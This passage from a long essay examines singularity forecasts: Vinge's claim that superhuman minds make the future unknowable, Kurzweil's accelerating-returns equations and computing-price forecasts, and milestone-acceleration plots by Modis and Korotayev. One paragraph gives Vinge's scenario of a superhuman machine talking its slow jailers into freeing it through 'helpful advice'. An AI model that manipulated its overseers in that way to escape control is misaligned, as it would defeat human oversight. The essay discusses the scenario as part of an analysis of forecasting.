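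Nick Bostrom went further, predicting that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also argued that if its creators gave it their values, it could make the world conform to them, so people could predict the outcome by finding out what the creators valued. This applies the chess player's forecast to the whole world, and it fails if the creators do not give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom accepted that this could happen, but only through a serious mistake. He also saw that knowing a machine's goal might not be enough to predict the outcome. Someone who knew that the goal was to maximise pleasure, for example, might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would do so.

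Bostrom also asked whether unpredictability was part of what "singularity" meant. If superintelligence arrived suddenly but people had correctly foreseen the results, would there have been no singularity, or would Vinge have been wrong about its nature? Chalmers later defined a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence, with no mention of prediction, so people could foresee a singularity in his sense.

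The philosopher Max More objected mainly to the speed. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and firms, and would have to work largely at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. If More was right, step 1 of the argument would become true only gradually, as greater minds gained influence, and predictability would decline slowly instead of collapsing.

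Timing soon became the main issue. In *Singularity*, a post to the list on 7 September, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that the world might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, but that Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson took Vinge to be arguing that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster. He objected that growth had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become far faster in the twentieth century with little effect on growth. Finney answered that computers might still do too little of the world's thinking for the effect to show.

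Vinge restated his two points on 16 September and added that they left the form of the post-human world entirely open. Hanson gave up and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This is a little unfair to the second point, which concerns what people can understand, but Vinge had offered no way to measure the loss of understanding.

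### Forecasting beyond the wall

Vinge made many forecasts, even though he thought people would have to discard their models. In 1993 he wrote that the post-human era could be "pretty bad", with human extinction one possibility. He also described minds that communicate far faster than speech allows, and lives that last as long as the universe. He suggested to Wired that the singularity might explain why people have found no sign of intelligent life elsewhere, which amounts to a forecast about other civilisations' superhuman minds. This conflicts with Bostrom's prediction, since minds that spread through space at near the speed of light should be easy to notice. By 1998 Vinge thought self-destruction better explained the lack of evidence.

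Vinge's argument against locking up a superhuman machine shows the tension most clearly. He asked readers to imagine themselves shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that over a few years of their own time, the prisoners would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Like the chess player, he predicted the result without knowing the moves, since he did not know what the advice would be. If the strong form were true, he could not have predicted the escape either.

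The strong form would also make Vinge's subtitle, *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, pointless. Bostrom argued that if nobody could predict anything about the singularity's results, nobody would have a reason to prefer one way of bringing it about to another. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking about the subject, and that some of Vinge's admirers rebuked anyone who tried.

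Vinge answered that he was describing scenarios and did not know what the future held. He said plausible scenarios could show people which symptoms to watch for and which strategies were safest. He wrote that thinking about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition was slow.

This works well for statements about what is possible. Someone who has no idea what a very powerful mind will do can consistently warn that it might kill everyone, but must equally allow that it might bring enormous benefits. Vinge went further when he argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour dangerous machines. That forecast depends on a model of competition and is compatible with at most the weak form.

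Some of his other forecasts do not conflict with this limit, because they concern what happens before greater minds exist, or what happens if they never do. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) called the singularity the most likely non-disastrous future. Two years later, he gave a talk describing futures without one. According to the Long Now Foundation's account, *what if the singularity does not happen*, one of these is a golden age in which population settles at around three billion and education develops far more of people's potential. He could consistently describe that world in detail, since nobody in it is more intelligent than a human.

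Vinge also revised his earlier suggestion that after the singularity, any goal that people could state, and whose success they could measure objectively, would be attainable. In 1998 he agreed that the physicist Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that are unattainable. Nielsen had refuted a forecast about the post-human world in advance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing can be known about that world.

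### A drop at one event

The idea that people cannot foresee the future of technology was old by 1983, but earlier writers had given different reasons for it:

| Writer | Why people cannot foresee the future | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Thought passes into a new phase | 1921, or about 2025 |
| Von Neumann, 1955 | Small technical changes transform politics and society | Already |
| Popper, 1957 | Nobody can know a discovery before making it | Always |
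| Vinge, 1993 | Minds greater than human decide what happens | Between 2005 and 2030 |

Adams came closest to Vinge, because he both made the comparison with a lower animal and gave a date. But nobody could observe the end of his ethereal phase. Vinge tied the loss of prediction to the creation of minds greater than human, which people could recognise at least in clear cases. This added a cause that Adams, von Neumann and Popper lacked. Vinge's claim would be false if such minds existed and people could still foresee events as well as before.

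Vinge proposed no measurement, but one is possible in principle. Suppose that people without help from machines answer yes-or-no questions about the next ten years, and get about 70% right in decade after decade. If their accuracy fell to 55% once greater minds existed, and faster progress alone couldn't explain the whole drop, that would support the weak form, while accuracy that stayed at 70% would count against it. The strong form adds more because it rules out more, but Nielsen's physical limits are enough to refute it.

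## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Vernor Vinge expected human affairs to change when the first greater-than-human minds arrived. Ray Kurzweil placed the change on a curve of computing power, which anyone can compare with computer prices. He also thought people could say a good deal about what would come afterwards.

### Four versions of the law

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil applied the law of accelerating returns to everything he regarded as evolution, from the first cells to computers. He argued that as order increases, the time between important events gets shorter. He explained the causes more fully in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). In his account, each stage of evolution supplies methods that help to create the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on it, and the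 growth rate itself rises. His usual example was the computer. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he recalled that engineers had designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used computers to work out many details of the next generation.

Kurzweil broadened the law before narrowing it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how his *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) extended it back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a universe saturated with intelligence. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), his main statement of the law is that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design, and this version is by far the easiest to test.

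The broader versions of Kurzweil's law are hard to test because progress in general has no unit. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He got this figure by counting ten years at twice that rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, which makes 20,460. This calculation applies to each whole decade a rate reached only at its end, and smooth doubling gives about 14,800. But nobody can check either total without deciding which events count as progress, and the physicist Theodore Modis criticised Kurzweil's choice of events. Computing power per dollar avoids this problem, and Kurzweil built his mathematical model on it.

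### Why the model never reaches infinity

The model starts with two quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power:

V = c1 W

dW/dt = c2 V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

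dW/dt = c1 c2 W

This is exponential growth at the constant rate c1 c2. If c1 c2 is 0.35 a year, for example, knowledge and computing power both double about every two years.

Kurzweil called the first assumption conservative, because one innovation often multiplies the effect of another. But the result depends on both relationships being exactly proportional. If the rate at which knowledge grows were proportional to the square root of computing power, knowledge would increase only as the square of time, and doubling times would get longer. With any exponent above 1, growth would be hyperbolic. Nothing in the model explains why research should stay exactly on the boundary between the two.

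Kurzweil's data showed doubling times getting shorter, so he added a third quantity, N, the money people spend on computing, and assumed that it also grows exponentially:

N = c3 e^(c4 t)

dW/dt = c2 N V = c1 c2 c3 e^(c4 t) W

The growth rate is now c1 c2 c3 e^(c4 t), which itself rises exponentially. The solution is a double exponential:

W = W0 exp[(c1 c2 c3/c4)(e^(c4 t) − 1)]

W grows faster than any ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. An algebra error at this step in the 2001 essay produced an exponent that grows only as the square of time. Kurzweil corrected the result in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book.

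Kurzweil's explanation of the law is that people spend more on computing because it has become more cost-effective, so spending (N) should depend on knowledge (W). His equation instead makes N depend only on the date, and it avoids a finite-time singularity only because it leaves out this feedback. If N rose even slightly with W, say in proportion to W^0.1, then dW/dt would be proportional to W^1.1 and knowledge would become infinite within a finite time.

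Kurzweil knew that similar equations have solutions that reach infinity in a finite time. His appendix includes one, the hyperbolic equation dW/dt = W², which he rejected because matter and energy seem to be finite and because a double exponential fitted his data. He also argued from the value of networks. Bob Metcalfe had proposed that a network's value rises as the square of the number of users, n², but Kurzweil thought this too generous and preferred n log n. The corresponding growth equation, dW/dt = W + W ln W, gives another double exponential. Whether knowledge reaches infinity therefore depends on how much value each new user adds to a network, and Kurzweil had no measurement of that for knowledge.

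Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that growth rates would remain finite and would only look infinite to people with today's minds. In 2006, the writer Kevin Kelly objected that an exponential curve has no special point, so a singularity always looks near. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, replied that he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite and seeing further is difficult but not impossible. This answers the complaint about infinity but doesn't establish where on the curve the horizon lies.

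### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil fitted his curve to 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, after adjusting for inflation, the fitted curve is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives about one calculation a day in 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second in 2000. The doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and would reach about eight months in 2045.

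To estimate when computers would match the brain, Kurzweil first estimated the brain's computing capacity. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which makes 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. By his formula, $1,000 buys that much computing in 2023. The 2005 estimate of 10^16 gives the same year. He thought a detailed simulation of every neuron might need 10^19, but that delays the date only to 2032. Kurzweil was right that large errors in the brain estimate hardly change the date, as long as growth is as steep as in his formula.

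The date of 2029 for human-level AI also depends on software. Kurzweil accepted that hardware alone would not produce intelligence, and he thought the most promising way to get the software was to scan the brain and copy its design. In 2005 he expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and he allowed a few more years for a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He had first公 predicted 2029 in 1999, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on it. In remarks that Futurism published, he called 2029 the "consistent date" of his predictions.

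Kurzweil used a far larger threshold for 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by a research project on the future of AI, he chose the mid-2040s because the computing capacity that people produce each year would then be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He rejected the early 2030s because intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough. The table shows what other thresholds would give. It uses his formula, ten billion brains at 10^16 calculations a second, and his figure of a trillion dollars a year in computing spending.

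| A year's new computing capacity, compared with all human brains | Year |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 |
| A thousand times as much | 2034 |
| A million times as much | 2042 |
| A billion times as much | 2049 |
| A trillion times as much | 2055 |

The curve has no break in any of these years. It reaches Kurzweil's own threshold in 2049, four years later than his well-known date of 2045, unless spending rises well above a trillion dollars. In 2024 Kurzweil kept the 2045 date but changed the reason for it, describing it as the time by which people, with their brains connected to AI, would have multiplied their intelligence a millionfold. That multiple and the one in his earlier threshold measure different things.

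### Successive S-curves before Kurzweil

Any one technology follows an S-curve, so its growth eventually levels off. Kurzweil explained a century of exponential growth in computing by arguing that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. He counted five such technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and chips with many transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he described 110 years of smooth progress and a trillionfold gain in computing power per dollar, with no visible effect from the Great Depression or either world war.

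The idea was at least fifty years old. In 1954 the American physicist M. Stanley Livingston plotted the energies that particle accelerators had reached. The energies reached by each type of machine levelled off, but new types kept the overall trend roughly exponential. Derek de Solla Price saw successive S-curves in the discovery of chemical elements. In the 1960s the American physicist Robert Ayres turned the idea into a forecasting method. He drew an "envelope curve" across the tops of the individual S-curves and extended it without saying which invention would come next.

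The roboticist Hans Moravec did the same for computers in *Mind Children* (1988). He plotted computing power per dollar since the beginning of the twentieth century, from mechanical calculators to microchips, and found a thousandfold gain every twenty years, or a doubling every two years. He estimated that a humanlike machine needed 10^13 calculations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to provide them by 2030. Kurzweil's requirement was 2,000 times as high, but he expected a $1,000 computer to meet it seven years earlier, mainly because the doubling time keeps shrinking in his projection.

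A series of S-curves need not produce exponential growth. Suppose each new technology improves performance a thousandfold before it levels off. If a new one takes over every 20 years, performance doubles every two years on average. If the next takes 40 years and the one after that 80, the average doubling time lengthens to four years and then eight. Kurzweil's explanation therefore assumes that replacements arrive soon enough to sustain exponential growth, which is much of what it needs to explain. It is also hard to refute, since any slowdown can be interpreted as a pause before the next technology.

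### What happened to the price of computing

The American economist William Nordhaus compiled an independent series in "Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing" (2007). He found that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the measure. This supports Kurzweil on the scale of the gain. But Nordhaus also found a major break around the Second World War, with much faster progress afterwards, whereas Kurzweil had seen no effect of the war.

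In 2011 Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested six long series for data storage, data transmission and the speed of computation. They rejected growth at a constant percentage rate in all six, and could not reject growth with shrinking doubling times. These results favour Kurzweil over Moravec, but they do not show that the acceleration was smooth, because a jump from one exponential to a faster one, as in Robin Hanson's growth modes, would also rule out a constant percentage rate.

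More recent prices fit the formula badly. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, studied 470 graphics processors, the chips engineers use to train most AI systems. They found that calculations per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. That is about a 64-fold increase in 15 years, while Kurzweil's formula implies a 27,000-fold increase.

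A single product shows a similar pattern. Nvidia's RTX 5090, its fastest consumer graphics card when it launched in January 2025, cost $1,999, or a little over $1,000 in 2000 dollars. It performs about 10^14 calculations a second at the usual precision for graphics, and Nvidia advertised 3.4 × 10^15 for much less precise arithmetic that is often good enough for AI. Kurzweil's formula gives 5 × 10^16 for that date. The card is about eight years behind his forecast on the first measure and about four on the second, which is reasonably accurate for a forecast made a quarter of a century earlier. His forecast for supercomputers was even more accurate. He expected one to match a brain by 2010, and China's Tianhe-2 passed 2 × 10^16 on the standard benchmark in 2013, although this was partly because governments had bought bigger machines.

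The lag matters more for the later dates, because the doubling time has stopped shrinking. If the number of calculations $1,000 buys at the card's ordinary precision keeps doubling every two and a half years, it will match a brain in about 2044 instead of 2023. With spending still at a trillion dollars a year, the billionfold threshold moves from 2049 to about 2125. Larger budgets and lower-precision arithmetic would bring these dates forward, and a new technology might restore the old pace. But Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to do so in the 2010s, and computing still relies mainly on flat silicon chips, although manufacturers now stack memory in layers.

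### From fast computers to intelligent ones

In "The Singularity Isn't Near" (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves accepted the progress in hardware but disputed the next step. A human-level machine also needs software, and according to AI Impacts' reconstruction in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, the three ways to get it are understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, and creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require science to accelerate enormously.

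They argued that scientific progress tends to slow down instead. In a passage that Kling quotes at length in *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that the deeper people go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake. A computer contains billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution shaped each structure of the brain for a particular purpose. On this view, better tools do not speed up discovery much, because the questions get harder at the same time.

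Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book. His better arguments concerned complexity and software. He argued that the brain can't contain a separate design for each of its trillions of connections because the genome is far too small to hold them. He estimated that the genome comes to about 50 million bytes once its repetitions are removed, and that perhaps half of this concerns the brain. He concluded that the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns. On software, he cited a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

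The planning example refutes the claim that software never improves as fast as hardware, but it covers only one well-defined problem. The argument from the genome proves less than Kurzweil wanted, because a short set of instructions for growing a brain does not explain how the grown brain thinks. Similarly, a page of rules can generate chess games that nobody understands.

Progress came mostly by the third way, creating something from scratch. Engineers trained large artificial neural networks on text and other data, while neuroscientists are still far from explaining the brain in detail. The complexity brake may well hold for neuroscience, but AI has advanced without that explanation. Kurzweil had also given most weight to copying the brain, and he expected blood-cell-sized robots to scan it from inside by 2030. But his 2001 essay mentioned neural networks that would learn by reading the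 world's literature. If his 2029 prediction proves right, it will be largely because of networks that learn this way.

### From cheap computing to a changed economy

A trillionfold fall in the price of something need not change much else. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (blogging as John Q, 2005) considered two possible outcomes if computers go on improving a thousandfold every twenty years. They might mostly do what they already do, very fast and almost free, in which case their contribution to economic growth would shrink towards zero. Or digital methods might take over one activity after another, as they had with photography and music, and each activity would start to improve at the pace of computers. He estimated that progress in communications had jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990.

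Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, the percentage by which people buy more of it when its price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, people spend more in total as computing gets cheaper, and if it is below 1 they spend less. Suppose computing starts at 4% of all spending, its price halves every two years for twenty years, and spending on everything else stays the same:

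| Elasticity of demand | Computing's share after 20 years | Its contribution to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.7% | 0.3 percentage points |
| 1 | 4% | 1.7 percentage points |
| 1.25 | 19% | 8 percentage points |

The last column multiplies the share by the yearly improvement in computing, about 41%. Growth continues at its familiar pace only if the elasticity is very close to 1, which is why Quiggin called it a knife-edge. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was a little above 1 but might stay near 1, because many problems may be like weather forecasting, where each equal improvement in the forecast requires multiplying computing power again.

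His argument is more useful than the usual objection that exponential growth must end, because it applies even if computing never slows down. It also means that even an accurate curve of computing costs can't by itself predict when society will be transformed. But the elasticity can change. If computers learn to do work that only people could do before, demand for computing could rise steeply after decades near the knife-edge.

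Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, developed tests of a similar idea. In the version of his model that Robin Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes, the number of workers is constant and technology makes capital 10% more productive each year. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace workers with information technology. Nordhaus sets it at 1.25. When it is above 1, machines can replace workers well enough that a labor shortage does not limit output. Capital then takes a growing share of income, and economic growth accelerates even though technology improves at a constant rate.

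In the long run, output in this model is roughly proportional to capital multiplied by its productivity. If people invest a fixed share of output, capital K follows

dK/dt ∝ e^(0.1t) K

apart from wear and tear. This has the same form as Kurzweil's equation with growing expenditure, so Nordhaus's singularity is also a double exponential that stays finite at every date. If the elasticity were below 1, output would instead approach a ceiling set by the number of workers.

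Nordhaus derived six signs that should appear as the economy approaches such a singularity, but the data contradicted four of them. Productivity growth, for instance, was slowing when it should have been rising, and wage growth was not accelerating either. Capital's share of income was rising, as the model requires, but slowly. He concluded that the singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

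These tests are much better than extending a curve of computer prices, because they look for the effects of substitution in the economy itself. Nordhaus's results show that the process had not started by the time he wrote, but they are weaker evidence about when it might start, because his data come from decades in which computers could replace people at only a limited range of tasks. Substitution might become easier once machines can do most office work or research.

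Economic growth since then has given Kurzweil's argument little support. He had argued that exponential technology drives exponential growth in the economy, and that after a recession output "snaps back" to where it would have been anyway. American output did not return to its earlier trend after the recession of 2008. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, growth between 2002 and 2024 exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book and argued that official statistics miss much of the value of free digital goods. They probably do, but this could conceal an acceleration only if the missing share of output grew every year.

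Kurzweil did worst with forecasts that depended on more than information technology. In 1999 he predicted that life expectancy would be over 100 by 2019, but the American figure that year was about 79.

### What Kurzweil added to Moravec

Before Kurzweil, Hans Moravec had published the long data series, the succession of technologies and a date for humanlike machines, and forecasters had used envelope curves for twenty years before Moravec. By the rule in the first section, Kurzweil's main addition is the double exponential. It rules out both Moravec's constant doubling time and a finite-time singularity, and it predicts a figure for every year that can be checked against data. Data up to about 2000 mostly supported Kurzweil over Moravec, but prices since 2006 have not.

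Kurzweil's second feedback loop, in which cheaper computing leads to greater spending, would have been a new cause if he had included it in his equations. His 2029 date is a real prediction that is still open. The 2045 date adds much less, because it marks when a threshold he chose will be crossed, and people could agree that this had happened without finding their lives transformed. His claim that all evolution accelerates has content only if someone can list the important events of history without choosing the ones that fit.

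## Milestones of history as evidence of acceleration

To support his claim that all evolution accelerates, Ray Kurzweil plotted major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The events come closer and closer together in a pattern so regular that it is probably not an accident, but it could come from the way people choose events.

### How the plot is made

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) plots how long ago each event on a list happened against the time until the next event. Both scales are logarithmic, so the distance from ten years to a hundred is the same as from a million to ten million. Two billion years separate the origin of life from cells with nuclei, while fourteen separate the personal computer from the Web. The points lie close to a straight line, along which the gap after each event is proportional to the event's age.

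Kurzweil took the data for another version from the physicist Theodore Modis. In that version, the gap between one milestone and the next is about half the age of the earlier one. For example, multicellular life appeared a billion years ago, and the next milestone came 570 million years later. Modern physics, the car and the aeroplane were about 100 years old in 2000, and the next milestone came 50 years after them.

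In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) collected 302 dates from thirteen lists. They included the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", lists from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, and one that the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer drew up for him. Modis sorted the dates into periods that get longer towards the past, choosing their lengths so that each contained one cluster of dates. The clusters became his 28 "canonical milestones". This method itself tends to space the milestones evenly on a logarithmic scale.

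He then needed a measure of complexity, and defined one:

importance = added complexity × time until the next milestone

If all milestones are equally important, the complexity that each one adds is inversely proportional to the time until the next one, so calculating it involves no measurement of the event itself. In Modis's list of 25 events, 135 million years pass between the first mammals and the next event, and 175 years between gunpowder and the next. By his definition, gunpowder added about 770,000 times as much complexity to the world as the first mammals did.

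### A chronicler in 1500

Suppose a chronicler writing a short history of everything picks events that happened 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago. The table gives the approximate dates for chroniclers writing in 2000 and in 1500.

| Years ago | Gap to the next event | Written in 2000 | Written in 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 years | 998,000 BC | 998,500 BC |
| 100,000 | 90,000 years | 98,000 BC | 98,500 BC |
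| 10,000 | 9,000 years | 8000 BC | 8500 BC |
| 1,000 | 900 years | AD 1000 | AD 500 |
| 100 | | 1900 | 1400 |

Each gap is a tenth of the one before. If the pattern continues, the remaining gaps are 90 years, 9 years, 0.9 years and so on, which add up to 100 years. The first list therefore converges on 2000 and the second on 1500, although both chroniclers followed the same rule and nothing special had to happen in either year.

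The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) proves this for any list whose events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline. The ages of neighbouring events on such a list have a constant ratio, so each gap is proportional to the event's age, which produces the straight line in Kurzweil's plot. The post suggests that people make such lists because they want to cover an enormous stretch of time and still include recent events that readers care about. Someone in 1600 would have found as many momentous events in the previous century as people now find in the twentieth, but a modern author might sum up that earlier century as "the Reformation". The post doesn't test this on lists that people wrote in 1600.

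Sagan's calendar provides some evidence that a chronicler's timescale can determine the spacing of events. He compressed 15 billion years into one year, so each day of his calendar stands for about 41 million years and each second for about 475 years. Between 570 and 210 million years ago, his events are 40 million years apart, nine times in a row. From the first Egyptian dynasties to the present, they are always 400 or 500 years apart. His list shows no acceleration over these five thousand years of civilisation because he listed roughly one event per second. Modis remarked that the calendar seemed to drive Sagan's choice of events. Events still get closer together over the list as a whole, but Sagan also moved to smaller units as he approached the present.

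In 2005 the American blogger Kevin Drum, in a *Washington Monthly* post, extended Kurzweil's line to the present and complained that the singularity should already have been imminent, not 40 years away. Kurzweil replied by email that "it isn't valid to extend a log-log plot". He was right that the plot cannot show the future, since its horizontal axis measures years before the present and never reaches zero. But if the plot cannot be extended, it cannot support a date for the singularity, though Kurzweil had titled it "Countdown to Singularity". Kevin Kelly objected in The Technium, his online book in progress, that a singularity always looks near, and his objection applies to any plot of this kind.

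### Fifteen lists that agree

Kurzweil argued that the straight line did not depend on his own choice of events. He combined fifteen lists from different authors and found the same trend, with some scatter. Modis had used thirteen of these lists. Two of the fifteen are by Modis himself, who acknowledged that the other twelve lists he used had influenced his first to some extent. He had added that first list partly because he needed data on the twentieth century, and only Sagan's list among the other twelve covered it. The most recent part of the trend, where the acceleration is supposed to matter most, therefore depends heavily on one person's judgement.

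Some of the lists show little acceleration on their own. Scientists at a 1991 symposium in Los Angeles on the history of life put the first animals at 600 million years ago, fish at 500 million, land plants at 400 million, coal swamps at 300 million, dinosaurs and birds at 200 million and flowering plants at 100 million. These dates are evenly spaced, and humans come next, at 2 million years ago. Three other lists, with 60 dates in total, deal only with human ancestors and their relatives. Combining them with histories of the universe therefore adds many events to the last 60 million years, far more than a history of beetles would.

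Shared habits of selection seem enough to explain the agreement. All these authors are human and wrote within a few decades of one another, and most gave more detail about the events that led to people. Their agreement shows that the trend is not unique to Kurzweil, but it can't rule out a shared bias.

The objection doesn't show that history failed to accelerate. Population and output grew far faster in recent centuries than in ancient times, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on anyone's list of great events. A fair chronicler would also be unlikely to find as many major changes in a billion years of bacterial life as in the last billion years. But the milestone plots would look much the same whether or not the acceleration was real.

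### Modis's S-curve

Modis used his milestones to argue that acceleration was about to end. He numbered them in order and fitted two curves to the complexity each one added. On the first curve, which he called exponential, each gap between milestones is about 47% of the one before. In calendar time this is hyperbolic growth, because the gaps add up to a finite time. The next milestones would come after 13.4 years, then 6.3, then 3, and all future milestones would arrive in less than 26 years. Modis thought it absurd that people still alive in 2026 would have seen all possible change.

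The second curve was an S-curve with its midpoint around 1990. On this curve, complexity continues to grow, but more and more slowly, and Modis expected the next milestones in 2038, 2083 and 2152. He also inferred from the curve's symmetry that the universe was about halfway through its life.

The S-curve fitted better, but neither fit was bad enough to reject. The choice between them depends mainly on the last few milestones, which Modis put at about 1900, 1950 and 1995. The gaps of 50 and 45 years suggest that the acceleration was levelling off. Kurzweil counted the personal computer as a separate event. If Modis had also done so and dated it to 1975, the gaps would have been 50, 25 and 20 years, and most of the levelling off would have disappeared. When Modis applied his method to thirteen events that Richard Coren had chosen, the midpoint moved to about 1860.

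About twenty years later, in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis compared the two forecasts with what had happened. The exponential fit had implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. The S-curve now put the next one at about 2033. These dates are five years earlier than those in the 2002 article because Modis counted from the last milestone, in 1995, instead of from 2000.

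Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, accepted AI as a milestone comparable to the internet. AI arrived at least eight years before the S-curve's date and at most 30 years after the previous milestone. By his own count, the gaps between milestones shrank from 50 years to 45 and then to 30 or fewer, so they were still shrinking after the supposed peak of 1990. He moved the peak to "around our times" and put the next milestone at about 2050 to 2052. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, again wrote that the slowdown may begin soon. He was right to reject the exponential fit, since all its milestones should have arrived by now. His own forecast has done less well, because the slowdown he first dated to about 1990 is still in the future.

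### Panov's series and Korotayev's equation

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar series at almost the same time as Modis, though neither knew of the other's work. His series has nineteen "phase transitions" after the origin of life, ending with the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He calculated that each phase was on average 2.67 times shorter than the one before, and that the series would converge in 2004.

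Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted one type of equation to both series. He measured the rate of development, y, as 1 divided by the number of years until the next milestone. For Modis's milestones, after rounding an exponent of 1.003 to 1, he found

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. The rate is about one milestone per thousand years in AD 29, one per century in 1829, and infinite in 2029. Panov's series gave nearly the same equation, with 1.886 in place of 2.054, an exponent of 1.01 and a date of 2027. Korotayev pointed out that Kurzweil had called this growth exponential without noticing that his own plot was hyperbolic.

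Korotayev at first doubted the milestone series because he distrusted many of the descriptions and dates, but the close fit changed his mind. His equation accounts for 99.89% of the variation in the Modis series (R² = 0.9989). But a high R² is easy to get when rates differ by a factor of hundreds of millions. Over a similar span, a list that places each event at random between a quarter and three-quarters of the way from the last event to the present typically gives an R² of about 0.997. Korotayev's equation still misses many individual gaps by a wide margin. For instance, it implies that the milestone after the first stone tools came about 1.1 million years later, while Modis's dates give more than 1.6 million.

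The date of 2029 depends mostly on the five milestones since the Renaissance, even though the data cover billions of years. If the equation ended in 2129 instead, the time between an event 10,000 years ago and that end date would change by only 1%, and by less for anything older.

Korotayev was also impressed that Modis and Panov had no sources in common, and that their lists hardly overlap for long periods. He took this as evidence that both had found a real regularity. It could equally mean that the choice of events makes no difference, as we would expect if the curve came from the way people space events on a list. Two lists of different events can both show how the pace of change has varied, but only if their compilers didn't search recent periods more thoroughly.

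Alexey Fomin's calculations, which Korotayev reports, give a better reason to take the human part of the series seriously. Fomin found that world population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between successive transitions in Panov's series, close to the factor by which the intervals shrank. If more people make more inventions, as Michael Kremer argued, milestones should come at a rate roughly proportional to population. But this could explain only the human part of the series, and it makes the milestones a rough substitute for population figures.

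Korotayev read 2029 as a turning point towards slower change, not as the date when change would become infinite. He expected technology to leave its hyperbola, as world population had done, and thought the slowdown had already begun. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan (2017) had claimed that Australian, Russian and American researchers independently put a crucial turning point near the middle of this century. Korotayev replied that the Australian had calculated no such date, that the American, Kurzweil, had not extrapolated his curve mathematically, and that the Russian, Panov, had put the date at 2004.

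If the acceleration had continued, Korotayev's equation would have implied new milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis found only one milestone after the internet, which supports Korotayev's view that the old trend has ended. But someone determined to extend the list could count the success of neural networks as the 2012 milestone and look for candidates for the other dates. Without a rule for what counts as a milestone, it is hard to refute either the acceleration or the slowdown.

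### Chaisson and the next step

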